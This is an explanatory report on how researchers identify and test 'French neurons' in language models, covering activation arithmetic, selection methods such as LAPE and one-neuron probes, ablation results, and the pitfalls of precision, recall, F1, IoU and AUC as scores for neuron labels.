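# Testing whether a neuron that activates on French text is a French neuron

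## What it means to call a neuron a French neuron

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. It contains thousands or millions of simple units called neurons, each of which turns a list of numbers into a single number. Researchers can record that number while the model reads. When they compare sentences in several languages, they sometimes find a neuron that is highly active on the French sentences and close to inactive on the others, and they call it a French neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reported one in Pythia-70M, a small public model with about 12,000 neurons.

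The observation is only that this neuron activated strongly on the French sentences tested. Anyone who calls it a French neuron also predicts how it will respond to text that nobody has yet run through the model, and usually implies that the model relies partly on this neuron to process French. Whether these claims are true depends on what the neuron computes from its input and how the rest of the model uses its output.

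### What a neuron computes

Before a model reads a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A preceding space can change how a word is split. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, "Harvard" is one token after a space but two tokens, "Har" and "vard", without one. A neuron produces one number per token, so a French sentence of ten tokens yields ten numbers, which may differ a good deal.

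The model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers that each add to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, so the vector for "table", a word spelled the same in English and French, can reflect that the words before it were French. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token's vector separately. The neurons in this report are the hidden units of the MLP layers.

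Every neuron has a set of input weights and a set of output weights, which stay fixed once training has ended. The neuron multiplies each number in the token's vector by the matching input weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a function that keeps positive totals and flattens negative ones to zero or close to it. The result is its activation on that token. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is:

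activation = f(input weights · token vector + constant)

The layer then multiplies the neuron's output weights by the activation and adds the product to the token's vector, where later layers can use it.

For a token vector (2, 0, 1), input weights (0.5, −1, 1) and a constant of −0.5, the total is 1 + 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the function sets negative totals to zero and leaves others unchanged, the activation is also 1.5. For the vector (0, 1, 0), the total is −1.5, so the activation is zero and the neuron adds nothing. The input weights determine when the neuron is active, and the output weights determine what it adds when it is. High activations on French sentences are therefore evidence only about the input side.

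A neuron *fires* on a token when its activation there exceeds a stated threshold. Much of the research on language neurons sets the threshold at zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) criticises this choice and compares the whole range of activations in each language, including negative values. If a neuron's activation is about 4 on French tokens and about 0.01 on German ones, it fires on both languages with a threshold of zero, but only on French with a threshold of 1. The claim that a neuron fires only on French is therefore incomplete without the threshold.

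After its final layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If "heures" follows "Le train part à huit", the loss at that point is 0.69 if the model gave "heures" a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. Researchers average the loss over many tokens, and a lower average means better prediction. To check whether a neuron matters, they can set its activation to zero and see whether the loss on French text goes up.

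### Neurons with several jobs

This arithmetic doesn't limit a neuron to one kind of input. A polysemantic neuron fires on several unrelated kinds. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher who had tested that neuron only on Korean and French sentences might well have called it a Korean neuron.

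The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features (recognisable properties of the input) than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in one layer that all fire on the phrase "social security" and on many other things. None of the three reliably identifies the phrase alone, but the sum of their activations separates it almost perfectly from the other token combinations the researchers observed.

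To separate such mixtures, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to reconstruct a layer's values as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Each direction on the list is an SAE feature, and its activation is its coefficient in the sum. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. People label SAE features just as they do neurons, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for both because the same tests apply.

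### Three claims in one label

Someone who speaks of "the French neuron" may be asserting any or all of the following:

- The neuron detects French. It fires on French text and on little else.
- The model uses the neuron to handle French.
- The neuron has no role outside French.

A neuron can be a good detector of French even if the model doesn't use it to predict French. Imagine a neuron for which 95 of every 100 firings are on French text and the other five are on chemical formulas. Suppose later layers use its output only when there are digits nearby. If a researcher sets the neuron to zero, the model's predictions on French prose stay exactly the same, but its predictions inside the formulas get worse.

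A different neuron might fire on French, Spanish and Italian, and later layers might use it to predict an adjective after a noun. Removing it would make the model worse at predicting French, so the model does use it for French. But the neuron doesn't distinguish French from Spanish or Italian, and its role extends to those languages too.

A neuron could affect only French text without detecting French or helping the model with it, though this case is harder to picture. Suppose a neuron fires on accented letters in any language. In other languages, such as Polish and Vietnamese, no later layer uses its output. In French text, a later layer happens to respond weakly to it and slightly raises the probability of some wrong words. The neuron then affects only French, and the model would be better at French without it.

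Experiments on real models have found similar gaps, though for groups of neurons. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) set groups of neurons in LLaMA2-7B to zero. They chose one group with an earlier method, which picks neurons by how often they are active in each language. Zeroing the neurons this method picked for Vietnamese barely changed the model's score on a Vietnamese reading test, which was 0.383 against 0.372 for the intact model. Le and Li chose their own group by estimating how much each neuron contributes to the output. Zeroing that group lowered the Vietnamese score to 0.223, roughly what guessing among four answers would give, but it also lowered the score on an English test from 0.458 to 0.352. So activity on Vietnamese was a poor guide to which neurons the model needed for Vietnamese, and the neurons it did need also affected its performance in English.

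*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) expresses part of this as a difference between a concept that a neuron encodes and a concept that the model uses. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding makes a similar distinction in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). Harding takes from the philosophy of cognitive science three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

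To apply the criterion about misrepresentation, suppose the candidate neuron fires on "Marseille" in an English sentence. If the model then starts predicting French words, one can reasonably say that the neuron misrepresented the English text as French and is still a French neuron. If the model keeps predicting English words, the firing suggests instead that the neuron tracks something other than the French language. Firing data alone cannot distinguish these cases, because they differ in what the model does with the neuron's output.

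### What counts as French

Even the claim that a neuron detects French is incomplete until "French" is defined. The word could mean at least four things here. For each meaning, the table gives one invented sentence that would activate the neuron and one that would not.

| Meaning of "French" | Fires | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Text written in French | Le train part à huit heures. | The French parliament votes on Tuesday. |
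| Text about France | The French parliament votes on Tuesday. | Le train part à huit heures. |
| French words in English text | The merger was a fait accompli. | Le train part à huit heures. |
| An instruction to answer in French | Reply in French: when does the train leave? | The French parliament votes on Tuesday. |

In ordinary text, the French language and the topic of France occur together. A French newspaper is written in French and much of it is about France, so a neuron that responds to either one would be active on it. The French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues examined also fires outside French text, on French names and on other tokens strongly linked to France. They regard these firings as exceptions to its main role, but add that proving what such a neuron represents would first require defining what French is.

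An instruction to answer in French needs separate treatment because it can be present before any French appears. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied translation prompts that end with the name of the target language and a colon. They copied the model's vector at that final colon from one prompt into the same place in another. In a 34-layer model of Google's Gemma family, copying from a prompt for translation into English, at around the sixteenth layer, switched most of the outputs to English. This worked just as well when the two prompts contained different sentences. Information about the particular sentence began to transfer one layer later. The model therefore represents which language to write in partly separately from what to write. But the experiment copied a whole vector of 2,560 numbers at a time, so it gives no reason to think that a single neuron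 holds the instruction.

"Text written in French" is a broad category. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) lists interpretations of SAE features that are specific to French. In earlier layers these concern verb endings, affixes and basic function words, and in deeper layers they extend to phrase boundaries and the links between clauses. A unit for French verb endings would look like a French unit in any test that averages activations over whole sentences, since almost every French sentence has a verb. Gurnee and colleagues warn of this problem, so they also recorded their neuron's activation on every token.

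It is also unclear whether a French word should count as French text when the words around it are in another language. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly features for French activated on French nouns, first alone and then at the end of a Spanish sentence. The activation was markedly lower after the Spanish words. The features may be following the language of the passage. If so, a test that counts every French word as French, whatever surrounds it, would wrongly record some of these cases as failures of the label.

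Machine-written labels tend not to separate these meanings. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues units inside language models, labels one unit in Pythia-70M "references to the French language or content related to French". "References to the French language" fits an English sentence such as "She teaches French". "Content related to French" could cover a novel in French, a news report from Paris, or both. The label was written by gpt-4o-mini, and the entry shows no score for how well the label predicts the unit's activity. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30 per cent of the labels that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL.

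The unit in that entry is also an SAE feature rather than a neuron, one of 32,768 in an autoencoder trained on the output of the model's first MLP layer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an MLP layer's activations, the numbers from its individual neurons, from its output, the vector the layer produces by combining those numbers through the output weights. The feature is active on 0.008 per cent of tokens in the sample, or about one in 12,500, which is very little for a general detector of French text unless the sample contains hardly any French. The tokens it most directly makes more likely include "furt" and "stadt", the endings of German place names like Frankfurt and Darmstadt. These tokens don't support the label, though they are weak evidence about a unit so early in the model because later layers can transform what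 it adds.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall describe how well a neuron detects French. Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that fall on French text, P(French | fires). Recall is the share of French text on which the neuron fires, P(fires | French). Suppose a sample has 1,000 tokens, 100 of them French, and the neuron fires on 50 tokens, 45 of them French. Its precision is 45/50, or 0.9, and its recall is 45/100, or 0.45.

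Huang and colleagues read a label strictly, as the claim that the neuron activates on all the text the label describes and no other text, so precision and recall should both be 1. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that high precision with low recall may mean the neuron responds to something narrower than the label, such as French nouns, and that low precision with high recall may mean it responds to something broader or is polysemantic. Neither figure measures whether the model uses the neuron.

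Research papers differ in which measure they call precision and which they call recall. Gurnee and colleagues treat the neuron's firing as a guess about the text, which gives the definitions above. Huang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a guess about the neuron, which swaps the two terms. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on pictures of pets, tested on six pictures of animals, three of which show a dog or a cat. For the label "animal", the neuron fires only on animals, but it fires on only half of them. By the definitions above, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, but the paper's table lists a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

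## How a candidate French neuron is found

Pythia-70M has 12,288 neurons, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the same family has 524,288. That is too many to study by hand, so researchers rank the neurons by a measurement that is easy to compute and examine the few at the top. These measurements depend on different aspects of a neuron's behaviour, so a neuron that ranks near the top on one can rank low on another.

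### Reading the top examples

The simplest approach is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, and read them. The website Neuroscope publishes such passages for language-model neurons. If the top 20 passages for a neuron are all in French, "French neuron" is the obvious label.

Reading the top-activating examples shows that French text can produce the neuron's highest activations, but it shows very little about lower activations, which are usually far more numerous. If a neuron activates on 100,000 tokens in the sample, the top 20 are 0.02 per cent of its activations.

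Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a neuron in Pythia-70M. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples fell on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Someone who read only those 20 would have taken it for a detector of one German word, but it also fires on many unrelated word combinations, such as "prime factors".

A somewhat safer check is to average the neuron's activation for each token in the vocabulary and see which tokens have the highest averages. In Pythia-6.9B, Gurnee and colleagues had found neurons that seemed to respond to particular kinds of athlete. The token averages suggested that most of these neurons respond to everything about a sport, including the names of its players. The supposed ice hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada instead. Similarly, a neuron for France could be mistaken for a French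 neuron.

### Comparing average activations

A researcher with labelled text can compare averages. The mean difference for a neuron is:

score = average activation on French text − average activation on other text

The researcher subtracts each neuron's average activation on other text from its average activation on French text, then ranks the neurons by this score. Quite different neurons can have the same score. For example, one neuron might have an activation of 2 on every French token and 0 on every other token. A second might have an activation of 40 on one French token in 20 and 0 otherwise, perhaps because it responds to a single verb ending. A third might have an activation of 7 on every French token and 5 on every other token, so it is active on all text and slightly more so on French. All three score 2, but only the first behaves as the label "French neuron" suggests.

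Pooling the other languages can also hide a neuron's activity on a language closely related to French. If there are eight comparison languages in equal amounts, and the first neuron is as active on Spanish as on French, its average on the other text rises only from 0 to 0.25 and its score drops from 2 to 1.75. That score could still put the neuron near the top of the list.

### A classifier with one neuron

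A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal values to predict some property of the text. A sparse probe may use at most k neurons. With k = 1, it predicts from a single neuron, so it learns little more than a cut-off and labels a text French if the neuron's activation lies on one side of that cut-off.

To compare neurons, a researcher fits the cut-off on one set of labelled texts and tests it on another. The usual score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

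F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A neuron with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.45 has an F1 of 0.6. The neuron with the highest F1 becomes the candidate, though picking the best of thousands can inflate its score.

Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a single neuron, averaging the results over seven models and more than 100 features, from parts of speech to programming languages. Choosing the neuron with the largest mean difference gave an F1 of 0.832, about the same as the 0.831 from a much slower search designed to find the best possible choice. A randomly chosen neuron reached 0.573, so an F1 somewhat above one half is poor evidence that a neuron is specially related to the feature.

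A high score guarantees that one cut-off separates the French texts from the other texts in that dataset, so what the score means depends largely on the other texts. If they are all English, a neuron that responds to any Romance language, or to accented letters, will score very well. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, searched Pythia-70M for German neurons with one-neuron probes and used English as the only comparison. They found 229 neurons that reached an F1 of at least 0.85 in at least one version of the model saved during training. These could include neurons that fire equally on German and Dutch.

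The same experiment shows that a neuron with a good probe score may have little effect on the model's predictions. Quirke and colleagues replaced the activation of each of the 229 neurons with that neuron's average on English text. For most of them, this had no noticeable effect on how well the model predicted German or English. But replacing the activation of the neuron with the highest F1, 0.97, raised the fully trained model's loss on German text by more than 10 per cent.

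Researchers can also score a neuron without fixing a cut-off. In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) took 500 texts in each of six languages, including French, and averaged each neuron's activation over each text. For each neuron, they sorted the texts by this average and calculated the average precision, which summarises precision over all possible cut-offs. For French, it equals 1 if every French text ranks above every text in the other five languages.

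For each language, Kojima and colleagues kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest. Their "French neurons" therefore include many that are less active on French than on other languages. These neurons carry information about whether a text is French, but most people would take the label to mean nearly the opposite.

### Entropy across languages

The methods above compare French with everything else at once. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, instead measured how unevenly a neuron's firing is distributed over a set of languages. Their measure, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), has become a common starting point for research on language neurons. The procedure is as follows:

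1. Run text in each language through the model. Tang's group used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language.
2. For each neuron, find its firing rate in each language, which is the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero.
3. Divide each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates over all the languages. The resulting shares, q, add up to 1.
4. Calculate the entropy of the shares: LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …).
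5. Keep the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest values.

LAPE is zero for a neuron that fires in only one language and highest for a neuron that fires equally often in all of them. With five languages, the maximum is ln 5, or 1.61 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms).

Suppose a neuron fires on 30 per cent of French tokens, 25 per cent of Spanish tokens, and 1 per cent of tokens in each of English, German, Polish and Finnish. One researcher tests it on every language except Spanish. The rates add up to 0.34, so French's share of the total is 0.30/0.34, or 0.88. A second researcher includes Spanish instead of Finnish. The rates then add up to 0.58, so French's share is 0.30/0.58, or 0.52.

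| Languages tested alongside French | French share | Spanish share | Share of each other language | LAPE (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, German, Polish, Finnish | 0.88 | not tested | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| English, German, Polish, Spanish | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

Although the neuron is the same in both rows, the first researcher may well report a French neuron, while the second has good reason not to. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the method's results depend on which languages are included, and that with only one language it offers no absolute threshold for deciding whether a neuron is related to that language.

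Even with a good choice of languages, a neuron with low entropy may respond to more than one of them. If a neuron fires equally often on French and Spanish and never on the other three languages, its LAPE is 0.69. If another fires on 30 per cent of French tokens and 2 per cent of tokens in each of the other four languages, its LAPE is 0.81. The neuron shared with Spanish therefore counts as more language-specific. This fits the method's stated aim of finding neurons that favour one or two languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them if its score is low enough.

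Such sharing is common. In the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 neurons, of which 6,082 counted as French and 6,154 as Spanish. The totals for all seven languages add up to 34,527, so each selected neuron counted towards about one and a half languages on average. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B. Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's total, and Romance languages also shared more neurons with one another than unrelated languages did.

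By contrast, Kojima and colleagues found an overlap of less than 5 per cent between any two languages. In one of their models, French and Spanish shared only 57 of 2,000 neurons. They studied different models, but part of the gap is probably due to their scoring rule, which gives a candidate French neuron a lower average precision if it is also active on Spanish texts.

Steps 3 and 4 also discard the overall level of activity. Rates of 0.0030 and 0.0001 give the same shares as rates of 0.30 and 0.01, so a neuron that almost never fires can have a very low LAPE. Tang and colleagues therefore also require a neuron's firing rate in at least one language to be higher than 95 per cent of all the rates they measured. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, this set the minimum rate at 0.515, which would exclude the invented neuron above despite its low entropy.

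A French neuron that passes both conditions in that model is active on more than half of all French tokens. This largely rules out a neuron that detects French verb endings, which would be inactive on most of a sentence. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied LAPE to programming languages and describes it as highly dependent on its thresholds. Because step 5 selects a fixed percentage of neurons, it can also return "language-specific" neurons from a model in which no neuron is especially specific.

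Two proposals from 2026 deal with shared neurons more directly. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* sorts the languages into two groups for each neuron and selects the neuron only if its activations on the two groups overlap little. The method can therefore record a neuron as belonging to both French and Spanish. The paper also describes a revision of LAPE by Zhang and colleagues, who count how many languages exceed the firing threshold for each neuron and put neurons with more than one such language in a separate category.

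None of these scores shows which property of the text a neuron responds to. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of script by rewriting Hindi in Latin letters. The words and their order stayed the same, so LAPE should have selected a neuron for Hindi as a language in both versions. But when they applied LAPE separately to each version in a small Llama model, it selected largely different sets of neurons. Across languages normally written in non-Latin scripts, the overlap between the two sets was typically below 0.3, where 1 means identical sets.

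Part of that difference could come from the selection, since a neuron just inside the lowest 1 per cent on one run may fall just outside it on the next. This is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because when Verma and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence and selected neurons again, far more of the original neurons reappeared. Spelling evidently mattered more than word order. French shares an alphabet with most of the languages it is likely to be compared with, so the equivalent worry is that a low-entropy neuron responds to accents or common letter sequences and has little to do with French grammar.

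Neurons chosen by their activity may also have very little effect on the model's output, as Le and Li's Vietnamese result showed.

### The French neuron of 2023

The best-documented case of a single French neuron comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who followed a neuron from selection through to an intervention and reported where the label failed. The study is now dated. Its largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of the leading models of 2023, and it used an early release of the Pythia models that the developers have since updated.

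The researchers used 28,084 sequences of up to 512 tokens from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, in nine languages: French, English, German, Dutch, Swedish, Greek, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian. They took each sequence from a random place in its document, partly because the opening of a speech may reveal the speaker's country. They averaged each neuron's activation over each sequence and trained one-neuron probes to separate French from the other eight languages. To save time, they trained probes only on the 1,024 neurons in each layer whose mean activation differed most between French and the other languages.

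This is a harder test than French against English, because a neuron for Romance languages would also respond to the Spanish, Portuguese and Italian sequences. Speakers of all nine languages also discuss much the same business, so a neuron for the topic of France has less of an advantage than it would on newspaper text. However, the researchers warn that the probes may be picking up a feature of style or topic, because the sequences are so similar. A neuron for French parliamentary speech could pass this test but fail to activate on a French recipe.

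Averaging a neuron's activations over a sequence cannot rule out that it responds only to French nouns. If a fifth of the tokens are nouns, a neuron that activates at 5 on nouns and 0 elsewhere has the same average as one that activates at 1 on every token. The researchers therefore also compared the candidate's activations on individual tokens inside and outside French text, and found that it was active almost only in a French context.

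The researchers also compared activations on the same token in different contexts. For example, a larger Pythia model has a neuron for the programming language Go that is active on "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use the word. The researchers suggest that one function of such neurons is to determine which language an ambiguous token belongs to. A French neuron could do the same for "table" or "page", which are words in both French and English.

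The last step was to set the neuron's activation to zero on every token of every sequence and measure the next-token loss again. In Pythia-70M, the loss on French sequences rose by 8 per cent on average, while other contexts were nearly unaffected. If the original loss had been 3.00, it would have risen to 3.24, and the typical probability of the correct next token would have fallen from about 0.050 to 0.039. That is a large effect for one neuron out of about 12,000. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, setting one neuron to zero raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent, equivalent to a rise from 3.00 to 3.006.

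The study doesn't establish why the effect is so much smaller in the larger model. Its general discussion of scale suggests that larger models may split a broad feature across several more specialised neurons, in which case removing one would leave the rest in place. The 8 per cent figure comes from one very small model, so it doesn't measure how important French neurons are in general.

Of the label's three claims, the study best supports the first, that the neuron detects French. The evidence covers a whole dataset, includes three languages closely related to French, and extends to individual tokens. But it covers only nine European languages, and even there the neuron has the exceptions already mentioned, such as French names in non-French text.

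The second claim, that the model uses the neuron to handle French, has good support in Pythia-70M, where predictions of French became clearly worse without the neuron. In the larger model, the support for this claim about a single neuron is much weaker.

Setting the neuron to zero has little effect on other contexts, in large part because the neuron is usually close to zero there already. The small effect is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for the third claim, that the neuron has no role outside French. Where the neuron does fire in other text, for instance on a French name in an English speech, the name may take up only three tokens in a sequence of 512, so even a sharp change in the predictions around it would barely move the average.

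Gurnee and colleagues think the neuron has a single meaning but call this "extremely difficult to prove". Even with an agreed definition of French, someone would have to check the neuron's behaviour over billions of tokens. The hardest possibility to exclude is that the neuron also activates on a second kind of input, one so rare that it never appears in a random sample and has no visible effect on averages, even per-token averages. To look for such inputs, they recommend also reading the neuron's top examples from collections of text unlikely to contain much French.

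## Measuring how well "French" predicts the neuron's activity

A neuron can fire at a much higher rate on French text than on other text and still fire mostly on text that isn't French. Most large collections contain much more text in other languages, so a low firing rate on that text can produce more firings than a high rate on French. The neuron's precision, meaning the share of its firings that are on French text, therefore depends on the collection as well as on the neuron.

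### When French is rare

Suppose a neuron fires on 90 per cent of French tokens and 1 per cent of other tokens. A researcher tests it on a million tokens, half of them French. It fires on 450,000 French tokens and 5,000 others, so its precision is 450,000/455,000, or 98.9 per cent.

The researcher then runs the model on a million tokens from a collection that is 1 per cent French. The neuron fires on 9,000 of the 10,000 French tokens and on 9,900 of the 990,000 others. The neuron hasn't changed, but its precision is now 9,000/18,900, or 47.6 per cent.

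If r is the neuron's recall, f is the share of non-French tokens on which it fires, and b is the base rate of French, then:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

With r = 0.9 and f = 0.01, precision drops to 8.3 per cent if one token in a thousand is French. A researcher can measure r and f on a half-French test set and use this formula to estimate the precision in another collection. But the estimate is very sensitive to f. If the neuron does not activate on any of 1,000 randomly chosen non-French tokens, f could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent. In a collection that is 1 per cent French, the precision could therefore be as low as 75 per cent.

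f is also an average over all other text, so it can be low even if the neuron fires often on one language, such as Catalan. In that case, an estimate of f from a sample with hardly any Catalan would be far too low for a collection with a lot of Catalan.

Average activations don't show any of this. If the neuron in the example has an activation of 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, its average is 0.90 on French and 0.01 on other text in both samples, a difference of 0.89. *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, a 2018 paper on image classifiers, uses a related index, which divides the difference between two averages by their sum and runs from 0 to 1. For this neuron the index is 0.89/0.91, or 0.98, even in the collection where most firings are not on French.

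*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) reports a unit in an image-recognition network that scored 0.813 on an index of this kind for pictures of maypoles, meaning its average activation was nearly ten times as high on maypoles as on other pictures. It scored almost the same for chainsaws. But among the pictures that activated it most strongly, the most common class was orangutans, with a precision of only 0.14. A unit that is inactive on most pictures can score this high because a few maypole pictures that activate it are enough to raise the maypole average well above the average for other pictures.

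### Strong and weak activations

A researcher can raise the threshold so that only stronger activations count as firings. Suppose the neuron in the example then fires on 50 per cent of French tokens and 0.01 per cent of others. In the collection that is 1 per cent French, it fires on 5,000 French tokens and 99 others, so its precision is 98 per cent.

This result supports the claim that strong activation means the text is French, but not that any activation does, because more than half of the firings at the lower threshold are on other text. The higher threshold also reduces recall, since the neuron's activation falls below it on half of all French tokens.

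Someone using the neuron to pick out French passages can reasonably ignore its weak activations, but an explanation of what the neuron does in the model has to include them, because even a weak activation adds the neuron's output weights to the token's vector, in proportion to its size. Suppose strong firings have an activation of 10 and weak ones an activation of 1. French tokens then account for 48 per cent of the firings, 98 per cent of the strong firings and 83 per cent of the total activation. Reporting precision at several thresholds is more informative than reporting it at one.

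Some researchers count a fixed share of inputs as firings, such as the 5 per cent with the highest activations. In a collection that is 1 per cent French, even a perfect French neuron would then have a precision of at most 20 per cent, because there would be five firings for every French input. With a share of 0.1 per cent, its recall could not exceed 10 per cent. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the share by trying several values on a small group of neurons, and remark that it is hard to find one value that suits every neuron. Whatever the rule, researchers should set the threshold before looking at the test results, because trying many thresholds and reporting the best makes the neuron look more selective than it is.

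### A neuron for paper titles

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers on arXiv. As a classifier of title tokens, it had an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles.

The F1 could be high because section titles make up very little of the text outside paper titles. Suppose each paper has 10,000 tokens, including 15 in its title and 20 in section titles, and a neuron fires on only those 35. A test set of 1,000 paper-title tokens and 1,000 tokens chosen at random from the rest would contain about two section-title tokens, so the neuron's precision would be about 99.8 per cent. Over whole papers, its precision would be 15/35, or 43 per cent.

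The label "paper title" was too narrow, but it was close, since the neuron also activated on section titles. A test set that deliberately included section titles would have exposed the problem. A French neuron could have a second trigger that is less closely related to its label, such as recipes in any language.

### Scores that use one number

F1 combines precision and recall, as in the probing studies. Another common score is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of French tokens on which the neuron fires by the number of tokens that are French, make the neuron fire, or both:

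IoU = French firings / (French firings + other firings + silent French tokens)

F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). The table gives both scores for the invented neuron that fires on 90 per cent of French tokens and 1 per cent of others at the lower threshold.

| Measure | Half French, lower threshold | 1% French, lower threshold | 1% French, higher threshold |
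|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| IoU | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

In the collection that is 1 per cent French, changing the threshold hardly changes F1. But at the lower threshold the main problem is that the neuron activates on other text, while at the higher threshold it is that the neuron fails to activate on French. If a researcher reports only F1, readers cannot tell which problem the neuron has.

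Two other scores don't require a single threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen French token has a higher activation than a randomly chosen other token, with ties counting as half. Chance would give an AUC of 0.5. If the invented neuron's activations have only three levels (strong, weak and zero), its AUC is 0.95 in both the half-French sample and the sample that is 1 per cent French. AUC compares one French token with one other token at a time, so it doesn't depend on how common French is.

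To calculate the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), the researcher lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall at each step, and measures the area under the resulting curve. This is essentially the average precision that Kojima and colleagues used to rank neurons. The invented neuron's AUPRC is 0.95 in the half-French sample and 0.68 in the other. A neuron unrelated to French would score close to the base rate, about 0.5 in the first sample and 0.01 in the second, so the same AUPRC can be good in one sample and poor in another.

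### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A useful score should be lower for a wrong label than for the right one. In the earlier pet neuron example, the six pictures show two dogs, a cat and three animals that aren't pets. Precision is 1 for both "animal" and "pet", so it can't rule out a label that is too broad. Recall is 1 for "dog", "cat" and "pet", so it can't rule out one that is too narrow. IoU is 1 for "pet", but 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

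Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests and applied them to 18 measures. Both tests start from a correct label, with every input marked as having the concept or not.

- In the missing-labels test, they erase half of the marks at random. For French, this would be like marking only half of the French passages as French.
- In the extra-labels test, they mark further inputs at random until the number of marks has doubled, as if many passages in other languages also counted as French.

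The score should fall in both tests. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 per cent of the neurons. The researchers ran the tests on units from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that fired exactly when a concept was present. The simulated concepts ranged in frequency from about half of the inputs to one in 10,000.

The following table gives the calculation for such an ideal neuron on a million tokens, 1 per cent of them French. The neuron's activation is 1 on French tokens and 0 on all others.

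| Measure | Correct label | Half the marks missing | Twice as many marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUPRC | 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.9975 | 0.75 |
| Difference in averages | 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 |

Reading a neuron's top examples estimates its precision at a high threshold, meaning the share of strongly activating examples that fit the label. Broadening a correct label can't lower this share, because every top example that fits the correct label also fits the broader one. Twenty top examples in French therefore support "Romance language" and "text in the Latin alphabet" as well as they support "French". In the experiments, doubling the number of examples marked as fitting the label didn't lower precision for any neuron.

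AUC and the difference in averages fail the missing-labels test. When the researcher erases half of the French marks, 5,000 tokens on which the neuron fires move into a group of 995,000 that are nearly all silent. These tokens barely change the group's average, and a token picked at random from the group is very unlikely to be one of them. In a collection with only 0.1 per cent French, AUC would fall by 0.00025 and the difference in averages by 0.0005, both too little to pass the test. Erasing half the marks noticeably lowered AUC for only 53 per cent of the units from real models, and the difference in averages for 60 per cent. A researcher who relies on either measure could label a neuron "French news" when it fires on all French.

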